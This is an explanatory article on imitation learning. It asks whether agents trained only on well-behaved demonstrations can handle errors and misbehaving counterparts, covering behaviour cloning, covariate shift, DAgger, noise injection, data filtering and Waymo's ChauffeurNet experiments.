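# Do agents trained only on well-behaved demonstrators fail when others misbehave?

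## What a demonstration teaches and what it leaves out

Imitation learning trains an agent by having it copy recorded behaviour. The agent may be a robot arm, a driving program, a game player or a language model, and the person or program it copies is the demonstrator (many papers write "expert"). Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to show than to specify. For example, a careful driver can supply thousands of hours of sensible driving without anyone having to define it. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, lets the agent improve by trial and error against a numerical reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that a good reward can be hard to design and that the trials can be costly or unsafe.

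Developers seldom train on every demonstration they record, and it is natural to keep the ones in which everyone acted safely. But the finished agent has to deal with counterparts, who may be drivers, users or trading partners, and some of them will act recklessly or try to take advantage of it. Whether an agent can cope with them after copying only good behaviour, around others who also behaved well, depends partly on how the copying works and partly on what the developers meant by "good" when they chose the data.

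### Copying as prediction

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. Developers collect records of situations together with the action that the demonstrator took in each, and fit a model that predicts the action from the situation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the training objective for a model that outputs probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right]$$

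$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $h$ is what the agent has observed so far, $g$ is the task and $a$ is the action the demonstrator chose. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the agent's rule for acting, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside it. Training changes $\theta$ to make the whole expression as small as possible, which means making the demonstrator's actual choices as probable as possible across all the recorded moments. The penalty for a moment is about 0.1 if the policy gives the demonstrator's choice a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01 (using natural logarithms).

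The average covers only $\mathcal{D}$, so a situation absent from the recordings adds nothing to the penalty, and the model's behavior there is a by-product of what it learned from other situations. The formula also has no term for harm. A demonstrator who brakes in front of a child teaches the model to associate braking with that scene, but the recording doesn't show the accident that braking prevented.

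A second difficulty is that an agent's actions affect what it sees next. A program that mislabels one photograph doesn't change the next one, but when a robot misplaces its gripper, the next camera image shows the result. The agent's own actions therefore push it towards situations unlike the recorded ones, and the gap between the situations seen in training and those the agent meets when it acts is called covariate shift. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. A human who is braking at one instant is almost always still braking at the next, so the model learns to rely on the previous action to predict the current one. This appears to work on the recordings, but on the road one mistaken touch of the brake becomes part of the next input, so the model predicts more braking and the car keeps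 braking where the human would have driven through.

How badly this turns out depends on coverage, the extent to which the training data include the situations the agent may later meet. Spencer and colleagues measure coverage by dividing how often the learner visits a situation by how often the demonstrator did. Coverage holds if this ratio stays below some fixed number in every situation. If the learner spends 1% of its time in a situation where the demonstrator spent 0.01%, the ratio is 100, and useful examples exist but are scarce. If the demonstrator was never in that situation, the ratio is infinite, and Spencer and colleagues conclude that an agent that strays into it has effectively no way to recover. The standard survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls it infeasible to collect demonstrations for every possible situation, even in problems of modest scale.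 Developers therefore have to accept some gaps, and some gaps matter more than others.

### Where the unrecorded situations come from

The agent itself causes some of the situations that demonstrations leave out. For example, a robot may knock over the cup it meant to lift and then face a cup on its side. It needs recovery behaviour, meaning actions that bring it back to safety after its own error. A developer who can still consult the demonstrator may let the agent make mistakes and ask the demonstrator what the agent should have done, which is the idea behind a method named DAgger.

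Other dangerous situations arise through no fault of the agent, because a counterpart was careless, as when a driver looking at a phone runs a red light. The agent then needs defensive behaviour, meaning actions that limit harm when a counterpart acts recklessly or with hostile intent. This is similar to defensive driving, which the US National Safety Council, quoted on the University of Delaware's *Defensive Driving* page, defines as driving in a way that avoids deaths, delays and expense "in spite of the conditions around you and the actions of others". The page also recommends that drivers leave themselves an "out", a way to escape. Defence therefore includes keeping a gap to the car in front before anything has happened, as well as making an emergency stop when something does. Recordings of calm driving contain many examples of drivers keeping a gap but hardly any emergency stops.

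Recovering from one's own errors and defending against other agents are separate skills. A car that can steer back to the centre of its lane after drifting may have no useful response to a van coming the wrong way. Both skills also require the agent to recognise that something harmful is happening, and it may be unable to do so even if it can perform plenty of suitable manoeuvres.

Careless drivers are about as careless whoever is next to them, but a counterpart that adapts to exploit the agent looks for whatever the agent handles worst and does it repeatedly. If an automated car always gave way when another vehicle nosed in front, local drivers would soon notice and do it every morning. An event that turned up once in ten thousand recorded journeys would become a daily one. The training data would then be a very poor guide to how often a situation occurs in use.

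*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies a milder case than the exploiter, a driver who follows an app's route advice only when it suits. If the app learned from an earlier version whose users all obeyed, its data contain no advice for places that only a disobedient driver would reach. This gap can arise without anyone making a mistake or driving dangerously. The paper proves that even an app that copies all the recorded advice perfectly can leave drivers with a strong incentive to disobey it.

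### What "well-behaved" can mean

Developers who say that they trained on well-behaved demonstrators may have any of three quite different datasets.

A well-behaved demonstrator may have been surrounded by people who misbehaved. If other drivers swerved and tailgated, the recordings show how the demonstrator coped. Choosing only well-behaved demonstrators doesn't remove these defensive examples, because the agent copies the demonstrator's response to the bad driving. Demonstrations can also show recovery from one's own mistakes. In the robot experiments of *From virtual demonstration to real-world manipulation using LSTM and MDN* (2016), people with no special skill showed a robot arm how to move household objects. They missed their grip, bumped the arm into shelves and dropped things, and each time they tried to fix the mistake. The researchers kept every recording, including the failed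 ones. The trained robot also corrected its own mistakes, and the researchers thought it would rarely have finished a task otherwise. Since the demonstrators had caused these problems themselves, the recordings gave the robot examples of recovery but not of defence against others' misbehaviour.

A demonstrator may also have acted well in calm surroundings, where nothing went wrong. The recordings then contain no response to things going wrong, however skilled the demonstrator was. Skill makes this shortage worse, because an accomplished driver slows early and keeps a gap, and so meets fewer emergencies than a poor driver on the same roads. *PARTNR* (2022), a study of robots that sort blocks into bowls, describes the same effect in an expert who makes no mistakes and so never visits the states that follow one. The robot reached states that no expert had shown it, such as a block in the wrong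 bowl. It learned what to do in them only after it had acted on its own and a teacher had supplied the right action.

The last possibility is that trouble did occur, the demonstrator handled it well, and a filter then deleted the whole episode. *To Err is Robotic* (2024) describes a dataset of 3,600 simulated grasps by a scripted program, from which the researchers rejected slow grasps and any that showed a grasping mistake. A grasp that slips and succeeds at the second attempt is slow and also contains a mistake, so either rule would remove it. The researchers report that their data contain very few demonstrations of recovery. Filters can also remove such episodes unintentionally. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes a common recipe that ranks demonstrations by total reward and keeps the top slice. Total reward depends on how hard the episode was as well as how well the demonstrator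 acted, so a skillful escape from a near-collision can easily earn less than an uneventful trip down an empty road.

Recording in calm surroundings leaves the same gap in the training set as deleting examples of trouble, but the gap is harder to fill. Deleted examples still exist somewhere and take little effort to restore, but if no trouble was recorded, someone has to go out and find it or simulate it. *Physical AI* distinguishes a dropped cup from a frozen camera, and a better filter would too. Both produce a failed episode, but the frozen camera corrupts the record, while the dropped cup shows where the robot's competence ends. The survey cites RoboMIND, a dataset of 107,000 remotely operated robot trajectories and another 5,000 real failures with notes on their causes, as an example of keeping the informative failures.

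### An invented example: 100,000 junction crossings

In an example with made-up numbers, a company records 100,000 junction crossings by careful human drivers. Of these, 99,900 are uneventful. In the other 100, a car cuts in dangerously, and each time the driver brakes hard and avoids a crash. Each crossing counts as one decision. A half-trained model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the driver's choice at the uneventful crossings, but only 0.01 to hard braking at the cut-ins.

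With all the data included, each ordinary crossing carries a penalty of about 0.1 and each cut-in a penalty of about 4.6. Cut-ins are one crossing in a thousand but make up over 4% of the total penalty, so training puts some pressure on the model to improve on them. The company can increase that pressure by counting each cut-in a hundred times, which makes cut-ins about 9% of what the model trains on.

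Suppose someone now adds a filter that drops every episode with hard braking. The rule looks reasonable, since hard braking is uncomfortable for passengers and often a sign of inattention. But it leaves 99,900 crossings and no cut-ins. Training therefore no longer penalises the model for mishandling a cut-in, and extra weight cannot help because there are no cut-ins left to weight. *Physical AI* states the general rule that weights control how often the model sees each source of data but cannot make up for missing behaviours.

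An open-loop test, which compares the agent's predictions with recordings and never lets it act, would barely reveal the problem. A model that is right at every ordinary crossing and wrong at every cut-in scores 99.9% on the original recordings, and 100% if the test recordings were filtered the same way. Once the company puts a fleet on the road, it should expect about a thousand dangerous cut-ins over a million crossings, because filtering the data did not change how often they happen at the junction.

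Suppose instead that in ten of the 100 cut-ins, the driver had enough room to just ease off. The filter keeps those ten and removes the ninety that required hard braking. A quick check would still find cut-ins in the data, but easing off was enough in all of them. The model may then learn to ease off even when a cut-in requires hard braking, although all its training examples were real, safe driving.

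A rate of one in a thousand is, if anything, too high. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which presents a driving dataset from the self-driving company Waymo, reports that an automated search for rare and difficult scenarios picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the driving it searched. Human reviewers then cut the share to 0.03%. Those scenarios include debris on the road and awkward encounters with pedestrians, so dangerous cut-ins alone would be rarer.

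### Why the gap may matter less than it seems

A model may be able to handle situations that were missing from its training examples. The filtered model has still slowed down behind thousands of ordinary cars, and a car that cuts in is also a car in front, only closer, so the model might brake harder without having seen it done. Robots do show this kind of transfer. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that often succeeds at more than 90% of attempts on tasks it saw in training and at 60 to 80% on tasks, or pairings of task and robot, that it did not see. The lower rate is impressive for folding laundry but would be alarming for an emergency stop.

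Theoretical results have also become more favourable to behaviour cloning. In older worst-case results, a clone's errors grew with the square of the length of the task. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a clone trained with the logarithmic penalty described above does not necessarily need more demonstrations for a longer task, so long as the total payoff stays within a fixed range and the family of possible models is not too complex. Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning gave excellent results on the usual benchmarks, though they took this as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy. Neither finding quite covers the junction example. Foster and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the clone works in the same world that produced its demonstrations, and filtering out the cut-ins breaks that match.

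Developers can sometimes create the missing examples from existing recordings. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) describes a method that slightly shifts the robot's recorded joint positions and trains the model to plan a movement whose later part rejoins the demonstrated path. Without any new demonstrations, the method made robots more robust across 51 manipulation tasks with three types of model. It suits recovery from small displacements because the original demonstration already shows where the robot should return. A recording of calm traffic doesn't show how to respond to a car that pulls out without looking.

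Another reason to filter is that a model trained on bad behaviour may reproduce it. Ai and colleagues tested this on laundry folding. They sorted their demonstrations by quality and speed and trained eight models from scratch, on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of the data, with and without labels that recorded how good each episode was and where the robot had made mistakes. Adding weaker data could make the model worse without labels, but with labels the model kept improving as the data grew, even though average quality fell. The labels let the model learn from clumsy folds while operators ask it for good ones. The researchers think filtering throws away a lot of valuable information.

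The same paper suggests that narrow data may not produce broad competence. When the team removed the fifth of the data with the most varied tasks, the model did much worse on unseen tasks than one that had lost a random fifth. Physical Intelligence had already used varied data in *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), training first on a large mixed collection and then on a smaller, polished one. Their intuition was that high-quality data alone rarely contain mistakes and so cannot teach a model to recover from them.

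Bad examples are most worrying when the agent copies everyone. In the junction recordings it copies one driver, and the car that cuts in is only part of the scene, so keeping the episode does not teach the agent to cut in. If the developers used every vehicle as a demonstrator, the agent would also learn to imitate the reckless driver, and they would have good reason to drop that driver's choices while keeping the other driver's response to them. The laundry example does not settle this for traffic, and even less for counterparts who adapt. Experiments with racing games, cars, route advice and language models test whether training only on calm data leaves an agent helpless and whether it can work out a sensible response on its own.

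## Recovering from one's own mistakes in a racing game

Super Tux Kart is a 3D racing game similar to Mario Kart. One of its courses, Star Track, floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) used this course to test how much an agent learns from copying good driving. A person steered the kart, which moved at a fixed speed, while the researchers recorded each game image and the joystick position, a number between −1 and 1. They shrank the images to 25 by 19 pixels and fitted a linear rule that calculates a steering command as a weighted sum of the colour values. The rule then steered the kart on its own, updating the command five times a second. After a fall, the game put the kart back in the centre of the track, and the researchers counted the falls per lap.

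Behaviour cloning did badly and did not improve with more laps of training data, even though each lap supplied about 1,000 examples. According to the researchers, this was because each extra lap of good driving mostly repeated the earlier ones and did little to show how to steer back after drifting towards the edge.

DAgger (dataset aggregation) also begins with a lap by the expert. The learner then drives, and the expert supplies the correct steering for each situation the learner reaches. After five rounds of one lap each, the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. With an earlier method, SMILe, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds, partly because SMILe's final policy picked at random among the policies from different rounds, including poor ones.

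The clone and DAgger used the same linear rule on the same track, so the rule could clearly keep the kart there. The clone lacked examples from the places where its own errors took it.

The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed how to recover when pressed against one. A clone that jumped too late ended up in that position and often stayed stuck. DAgger's players also got stuck in the early rounds, but they learned to get free by training on the actions the planner chose for those moments.

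Ross and colleagues also tried a task in which mistakes do less damage. A program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess at the previous letter as a hint for the next. It got 82% of letters right without the hint and 83.6% after training with hints that were always correct. DAgger, which used the program's own guesses as hints during training, including wrong ones, raised this to 85.5%. The gain was small because earlier guesses affected only a small part of the program's next input.

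Engineers had run into this problem on real roads some twenty years before. ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van after copying a human driver for about five minutes. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau pointed out that a person who keeps to the centre of the road never shows the network how to get back there. To supply the missing views, he used software that shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van had been up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course. The software labelled each new image with the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for.

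The van then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, its top speed. The trick worked because simple geometry was enough to calculate both the view from a metre to the left and the correct response to it. Later driving systems have also used such synthetic shifts, but shifting the view does not change how other road users behave.

### DAgger step by step

DAgger replaces Pomerleau's geometry with an expert who answers questions. It runs as follows:

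1. The expert performs the task, and the developers record each situation with the expert's action.
2. The developers train a policy on the recordings.
3. The new policy performs the task, mistakes included, and the developers record the situations it reaches.
4. The expert gives the action it would have taken in each of those situations.
5. The developers add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 3.

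After a set number of rounds they keep whichever policy did best in validation.

The learner's driving determines only which views appear in the new examples, and the expert supplies the action to copy for each view. If the kart drifts left and the expert would have steered right, the new example pairs the view from the left of the track with steering right.

In the early rounds, the policy may be so poor that it spends time in places a better policy would never reach. The developers can therefore let the expert make some of the decisions in step 3 and reduce the expert's share each round. This made little difference in Mario. On stages about 4,250 long, players covered an average distance of 3,030 when the expert's share halved each round and 2,980 when the expert made decisions only in the first round. The researchers suspected that the expert's help got Mario unstuck in places where he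 would otherwise have produced hundreds of nearly identical examples.

Keeping the old data helps the policy retain what it learned, and it also matters for the theory. Each policy determines the situations on which it will be judged, so the learner's problem changes whenever the policy does. Ross and colleagues borrowed a result from online learning, the study of predictors that must keep choosing as the problem changes. Under certain conditions on the penalty, a learner that always picks the policy that best fits all past rounds will, on average, do nearly as well as the best single policy in hindsight. At least one policy in the sequence must then do well in the situations it produces itself.

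### How one mistake becomes many

Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, where 0 is perfect. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$ for the whole task, and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. A clone chooses a different action from the expert's with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the situations that the expert visits. Its cost then satisfies

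$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The square arises because a mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps, and each mistake may spoil up to $T$ steps, since it can take the clone somewhere the expert never went. The low error rate $\varepsilon$ does not measure how the clone behaves there. Ross and colleagues note that on some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of the length, so a better proof cannot remove the square for every task.

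For a policy whose error rate $\varepsilon$ holds in the situations that the policy itself reaches, the limit is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof uses a series of runs in which the learner acts for the first few steps and the expert finishes the task. Each time the handover moves one step later, the learner makes one more decision. It gets that decision wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ on average, and the error adds at most $u$. Going from a run that is all expert to one that is all learner takes $T$ such changes, so the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. After enough rounds, DAgger comes within a constant of this limit, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected.

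An example with $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ shows how much repair matters. Suppose that the agent has a 1% chance of making its first error at each step, and that after this error every step costs 1, including the one on which it happened. The chance that the agent has gone wrong by step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$, so the expected cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right) \approx 37.$$

If the agent instead corrects each error immediately, it is off course for one step per error, and the expected total is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$. The agent makes errors at the same rate in both cases. If each error puts it off course for five steps, the expected total is at most 5.

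Making the agent more accurate helps much less than having it repair its errors. If it still doesn't repair them, halving the error rate to 0.5% reduces the steps lost from about 37 to about 22. The difference that repair makes grows with the length of the task. At the original error rate, an agent loses about 114 steps of a 200-step task without repair, compared with 2 with repair.

The symbol $\varepsilon$ measures different errors in the two formulas. For the clone, it measures errors on the expert's path. DAgger has to fit the middle of the track, the edge and everything between with one policy, so its error rate may well be higher. The linear steering rule could fit all of these, but a cruder rule might have lost accuracy in the middle while learning to steer at the edge.

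### Asking the expert, or jolting the expert's hand

DAgger needs an expert it can query during training, and the expert must be able to recover from the agent's errors. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is. If a mistake can't be undone, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the formula guarantees no improvement over cloning. Mistakes in Super Tux Kart were easy to recover from because a kart that fell off the track was immediately returned to its centre. When a crash is irreversible, the expert's corrections can help only before it happens, by showing the agent how to avoid it.

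DAgger also requires a half-trained policy to act, which can be dangerous in the real world. In *Iterative Imitation Policy Improvement for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) therefore ran DAgger in a simulation built from recorded traffic rather than on real roads. Labeling more than 500,000 simulated frames by hand would have been tedious, so they used a route-planning program as the expert. In the simpler version of their method, they consulted it only about the frames leading up to a crash.

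Noise injection gets some of the benefit without handing control to the learner. While the expert performs the task, a computer adds small random disturbances to the expert's actions. These push the arm or vehicle slightly off course, and the recording captures how the expert corrects it. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) tuned the disturbances to resemble the errors of the policy they were training, so a less accurate policy calls for larger disturbances. According to *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), DART draws the disturbances from a bell curve and repeatedly adjusts its width during data collection.

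Laskey and colleagues compared noise injection with DAgger on simulated walking robots. On the humanoid, their most complex task, the noise lowered the expert's score by only 5% during training, whereas DAgger had to run policies that scored 80% below the expert. When human teachers taught a real robot to pick objects out of clutter, noise injection did 62% better than cloning on average.

Random jolts don't imitate some errors well, though. A learner that always mistakes a shadow for the edge of the road will err in the same direction each time, and independent jolts rarely produce such a consistent pattern.

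### How far can demonstrations alone go?

Ross and colleagues took the clone's error rate as given. Foster and colleagues, whose more favourable results for cloning came up earlier, asked how quickly errors disappear as demonstrations accumulate. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a clone trained with the logarithmic penalty falls short of the expert's total payoff by at most

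$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

$R$ is the range of the total payoff, $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training chooses among. The length of the task doesn't appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.01$, the shortfall is at most about 1.5% of $R$.

The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. The loss from one departure from the expert is at most $R$, however long the run, so the proof focuses on the chance of departing at all. Long demonstrations also make it easy to rule out a wrong policy that would soon depart from the expert in a long run. The chance that the trained policy departs anywhere in a run therefore need not rise with the run's length.

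Foster and colleagues also proved that under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during training, including DAgger, can do better in general without further assumptions about the policies.

The guarantee requires the candidate policies to use the same parameters at every step, as most modern neural networks do, and to include the expert's own policy. If the expert's policy is missing, a small unavoidable error can again do more harm on longer tasks. A linear rule applied to a few hundred pixels almost certainly could not reproduce a person's steering exactly, so the guarantee does not cover the kart.

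In Foster and colleagues' experiments, clones of a simulated walker and of an Atari player did no worse on longer tasks. A clone that had to close brackets in the right order did worse on longer sequences, because they required a more complicated expert.

Foster and colleagues also constructed a two-step task in which DAgger easily outperforms cloning. The expert's first move is so intricate that a clone needs a great many demonstrations to copy it. But any error at the first step is easy to correct at the second, so a learner that can ask for corrections succeeds after a handful of attempts without mastering the first move. They call the task somewhat contrived, but it illustrates why recovery is worth teaching even to an agent that could in principle learn to avoid the error.

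Robots bring a different difficulty, because their actions are continuous. A chess program either chooses the expert's move or doesn't, but a robot can be slightly wrong at every step, for example by steering at 0.31 when the expert chose 0.30. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the reassuring theory doesn't apply here, because it relies on matching the expert's action exactly most of the time. The paper also proves that for some tasks the clone's error in use must exceed its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Up to a constant and a ceiling, the factor is $1.05^T$ for a task of $T$ steps, which is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200.

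Cloning can fail in these tasks even though the expert is smooth and predictable and the effect of any nudge dies away quickly if the clone does nothing. The proof uses two possible worlds that the demonstrations do not fully distinguish. Each world's expert keeps that world stable, but the same behavior would make the other world unstable. A clone that matches the recordings may therefore apply the wrong world's corrections, which enlarge the errors they were meant to shrink. In a simulation of such a system, all the trained policies ended up with larger errors than a policy that did nothing.

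The theorem covers clones that respond smoothly to the current situation, with at most some random variation that is the same everywhere. Modern robot policies often fall outside it because many commit to a short sequence of actions at a time (action chunking) or generate actions by diffusion, which is borrowed from image generators. Both techniques reduced the errors in the simulation. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the system is unstable, so that a nudge grows when nobody corrects it, then for some tasks no method can keep errors from growing exponentially when it learns from the expert's recordings alone.

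More varied demonstrations can also keep errors from growing. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that simple cloning works if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, even when the system would be unstable without the expert's corrections. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) reached a related conclusion about noise injection in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. Disturbances reveal how the expert responds in the directions where errors grow fastest, which a perfect demonstration may never explore. Keeping only the neatest demonstrations reduces this variety because they stay close together.

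### Corrections for robots and software agents

Robot developers now deliberately collect untidy data. The mixed first stage of π0's training used more than 10,000 hours of robot data. Black and colleagues think a robot trained only on such data would be inefficient and unreliable. They think that adding polished demonstrations gives it good habits, and that it still has "a repertoire of recoveries and corrections" for when those habits fail. But many of those recoveries are from mistakes made by human operators, and a robot may make mistakes that people don't.

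Physical Intelligence's next step was closer to DAgger. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) had robots fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso while an operator watched some of the attempts and took control when something went wrong. The operator chose when to step in, so nobody had to label every moment. The researchers could keep the whole episode for training, including the part that led to the mistake. A second model estimated how far each action had advanced the task, and the robot's policy received a label marking whether the action was an improvement. Human corrections always counted as improvements.

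On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Reinforcement learning contributed to these gains, so they don't measure the value of corrections alone. Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections could fix everything, because taking over disrupts the robot's work and even skilled operators are inconsistent. They use takeovers mainly to correct large mistakes and leave finer matters such as speed to trial and error. DAgger's theory assumes a reliable expert, which is easier to provide for a game than for a robot's kitchen tasks.

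By 2026 the company was also training on attempts by its earlier models, including failed ones. Ai and colleagues used the quality labels described earlier to keep π0.7 from copying the bad attempts.

Language-model agents face the same problem when they work through many turns. An agent that repairs software reads files, runs tests and edits code, and everything it has done becomes part of its input. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, found that a student model's work drifted further from its teacher's as a task went on. They let the student begin each task and had a stronger model take over at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one case the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it, and the stronger model then found it, fixed it and tested the repair.

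The researchers kept only the attempts whose final code passed all the tests and trained the student only on the stronger model's turns. This filter depended only on the final code, so attempts that began badly could stay in the data. The researchers also discarded attempts in which a model repeated itself, such as by taking the same action three times in a row, because training on these loops could severely damage the student.

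The method improved on ordinary imitation by a relative 14% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion. The larger model solved 40.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Another model of the same size, trained on complete demonstrations, solved 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it, but its developers had reported 40.2%. The benefit over ordinary imitation is therefore clearer within Lauffer and colleagues' own experiments than in comparisons with results from other laboratories.

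*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. The student and teacher each take some of the turns in a task, and the student learns from the teacher's answers. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters trained this way made consistent gains on software problems held out from training.

### Situations that never come up in training

DAgger collects expert responses only to situations that occur during training. These depend on the learner's mistakes and on how everyone else in the training environment behaves. Mario's stages contained enemies, so the training data included the planner's responses to them. For Star Track, Ross and colleagues describe no rival karts. A kart trained there might well survive a bump from a rival, because being knocked towards the edge looks much like drifting there. But it would have no examples of giving a rival room,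 or of dealing with one that hits it every time it returns to the centre.

Yin and colleagues did include other vehicles in their traffic simulation. Across seven scenes, DAgger with the simpler way of choosing frames raised the share of successful drives from 39–77% to 82–92%. But the other vehicles only replayed their recorded paths. They would not brake for the learner, which made the test harder in one respect, but they also would not chase it or exploit its caution. If nobody in the recordings drove aggressively, more rounds of DAgger would not expose the learner to an aggressive driver.

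The route-advice problem described earlier needs a multi-agent version of DAgger, in which the expert also gives advice for places that only a disobedient driver would reach. In traffic, even how much harm a mistake does depends on who is nearby. A car that drifts out of its lane may lose a second moving back if the driver beside it is patient, but it may crash if that driver refuses to give way. The $u$ in DAgger's guarantee can therefore be small with the drivers present in training and very large with others.

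## A driving network trained on 60 days of expert driving

Pomerleau trained his van on about five minutes of human driving. Almost three decades later, *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) trained a neural network at Waymo on about 60 days of expert driving. The paper gives the number of training examples as 30 million in one place and about 26 million in another. The researchers left out long stretches in which the car stood still. They also left out highway driving, because the network's input covered only 64 metres ahead. The recordings contained no real collisions.

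The network's input was a top-down picture of an area 80 metres square. A separate perception system located the cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and software drew them as boxes on the picture. Other layers showed the lanes, traffic lights, speed limits and intended route, along with the car's own path over the past eight seconds. The network predicted where the car should be at ten moments over the next two seconds, and a controller converted those points into steering and acceleration. This design meant the network didn't have to learn to detect objects in camera images. It also made scenes easy to edit, since moving a box on a drawing takes far less work than moving a car in a photograph.

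The researchers first had to stop the network from using the car's recent braking to predict more braking, as in the yellow-light example. In half of the training examples, they erased the car's past path and kept only its current position.

Even with this fix, plain imitation was not enough. The network could follow lanes and stop for signs and red lights, but when a car was parked on a narrow street, it often got stuck behind it or hit it, even when there was room to pass. Bansal and colleagues blamed these failures on covariate shift. They wanted to avoid reinforcement learning and methods like DAgger that need an expert on call, so they created the missing situations from their existing recordings.

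### Manufacturing mistakes

Their first remedy was to alter stretches of recorded driving by shifting the car's position in the middle by a random amount of up to 0.5 metres along each axis. They also turned the car by up to π/3 radians (60 degrees) either way. Software then fitted a smooth path from the original start, through the shifted point, to the original end. This gave the network an example of a car that is out of place and then returns to its course.

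Pomerleau had done something similar with camera images. Bansal and colleagues went further by keeping shifted paths that ran off the road or through another vehicle, and discarding only those with impractically sharp curves. They weighted each shifted example one tenth as much as a real one so that the network would not learn to swerve habitually.

The second remedy was to penalise harm directly, which the imitation objective does not do. The collision loss measures how far the network's planned position overlaps with other road users:

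$$\mathcal{L}_{collision} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x}\sum_{y} B_k(x,y)\cdot Obj_k^{gt}(x,y)$$

$W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the picture, both 400 pixels, and each pixel is 20 centimetres across. $B_k(x,y)$ is the network's estimated likelihood that its own car will cover the pixel at $(x,y)$ at the $k$-th future moment. $Obj_k^{gt}(x,y)$ is 1 if another road user covered that pixel in the recording and 0 if not. If a parked van covers 50 pixels, or two square metres, of the car's planned position, and the likelihood at each is 0.8, the loss is 50 × 0.8 / 160,000 = 0.00025. If nothing overlaps, the loss is zero. Similar terms penalised leaving the road and straying from the intended path.

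On ordinary recordings, this penalty soon has almost no effect on training. The network's early guesses are poor, and the penalty pushes them away from any cars they overlap. But the network quickly learns to predict something close to the recorded path, which never touches another car, so the overlap and the penalty are zero in almost every example. The shifted examples solve this by adding artificial collisions. If the car starts half a metre closer to a parked van and the fitted path clips the van's corner, the penalty stays above zero for as long as the network follows that path.

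This creates a contradiction, because the imitation loss still rewards the network for copying the fitted path, which in this example hits the van. The third remedy was to switch the imitation loss off at random. The total loss is

$$w\,I + P,$$

where $I$ adds up the imitation terms and $P$ mainly the penalties for collisions, leaving the road and straying from the path. For each example, the weight $w$ was 0 or 1 with equal probability. When it was 0, the network had no reason to copy a bad path and only had to avoid the penalties. Bansal and colleagues called this imitation dropout, and they compared it with the simpler option of halving the imitation weight in every example.

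### A parked car, a bad start and a slow car

The researchers trained five versions of the network, adding the remedies one at a time, and tested each version in simulation. All five did well on simple tasks such as stopping at red lights. The harder tests had 20 scenarios of each kind, so each scenario accounts for five percentage points.

| Model | Training | Parked car: passes / hits / stuck | Off-centre start: recovers | Slow car: slows / hits / stuck |
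|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Imitation only | 20 / 50 / 30% | 0% | 75 / 0 / 25% |
| M1 | M0 plus shifted examples | 55 / 45 / 0% | 50% | 95 / 5 / 0% |
| M2 | M1 plus penalties | 40 / 60 / 0% | 50% | 95 / 5 / 0% |
| M3 | M2 with half the imitation weight | 55 / 45 / 0% | 100% | 100 / 0 / 0% |
| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | 90 / 10 / 0% | 100% | 85 / 5 / 10% |

The clearest result is for the off-centre starts, in which the car approached a bend from the wrong position and at the wrong angle. Despite training on 60 days of good driving, M0 never steered back to the middle of the lane. M1 and M2 recovered only at the lower speeds, while M3 and M4 recovered every time.

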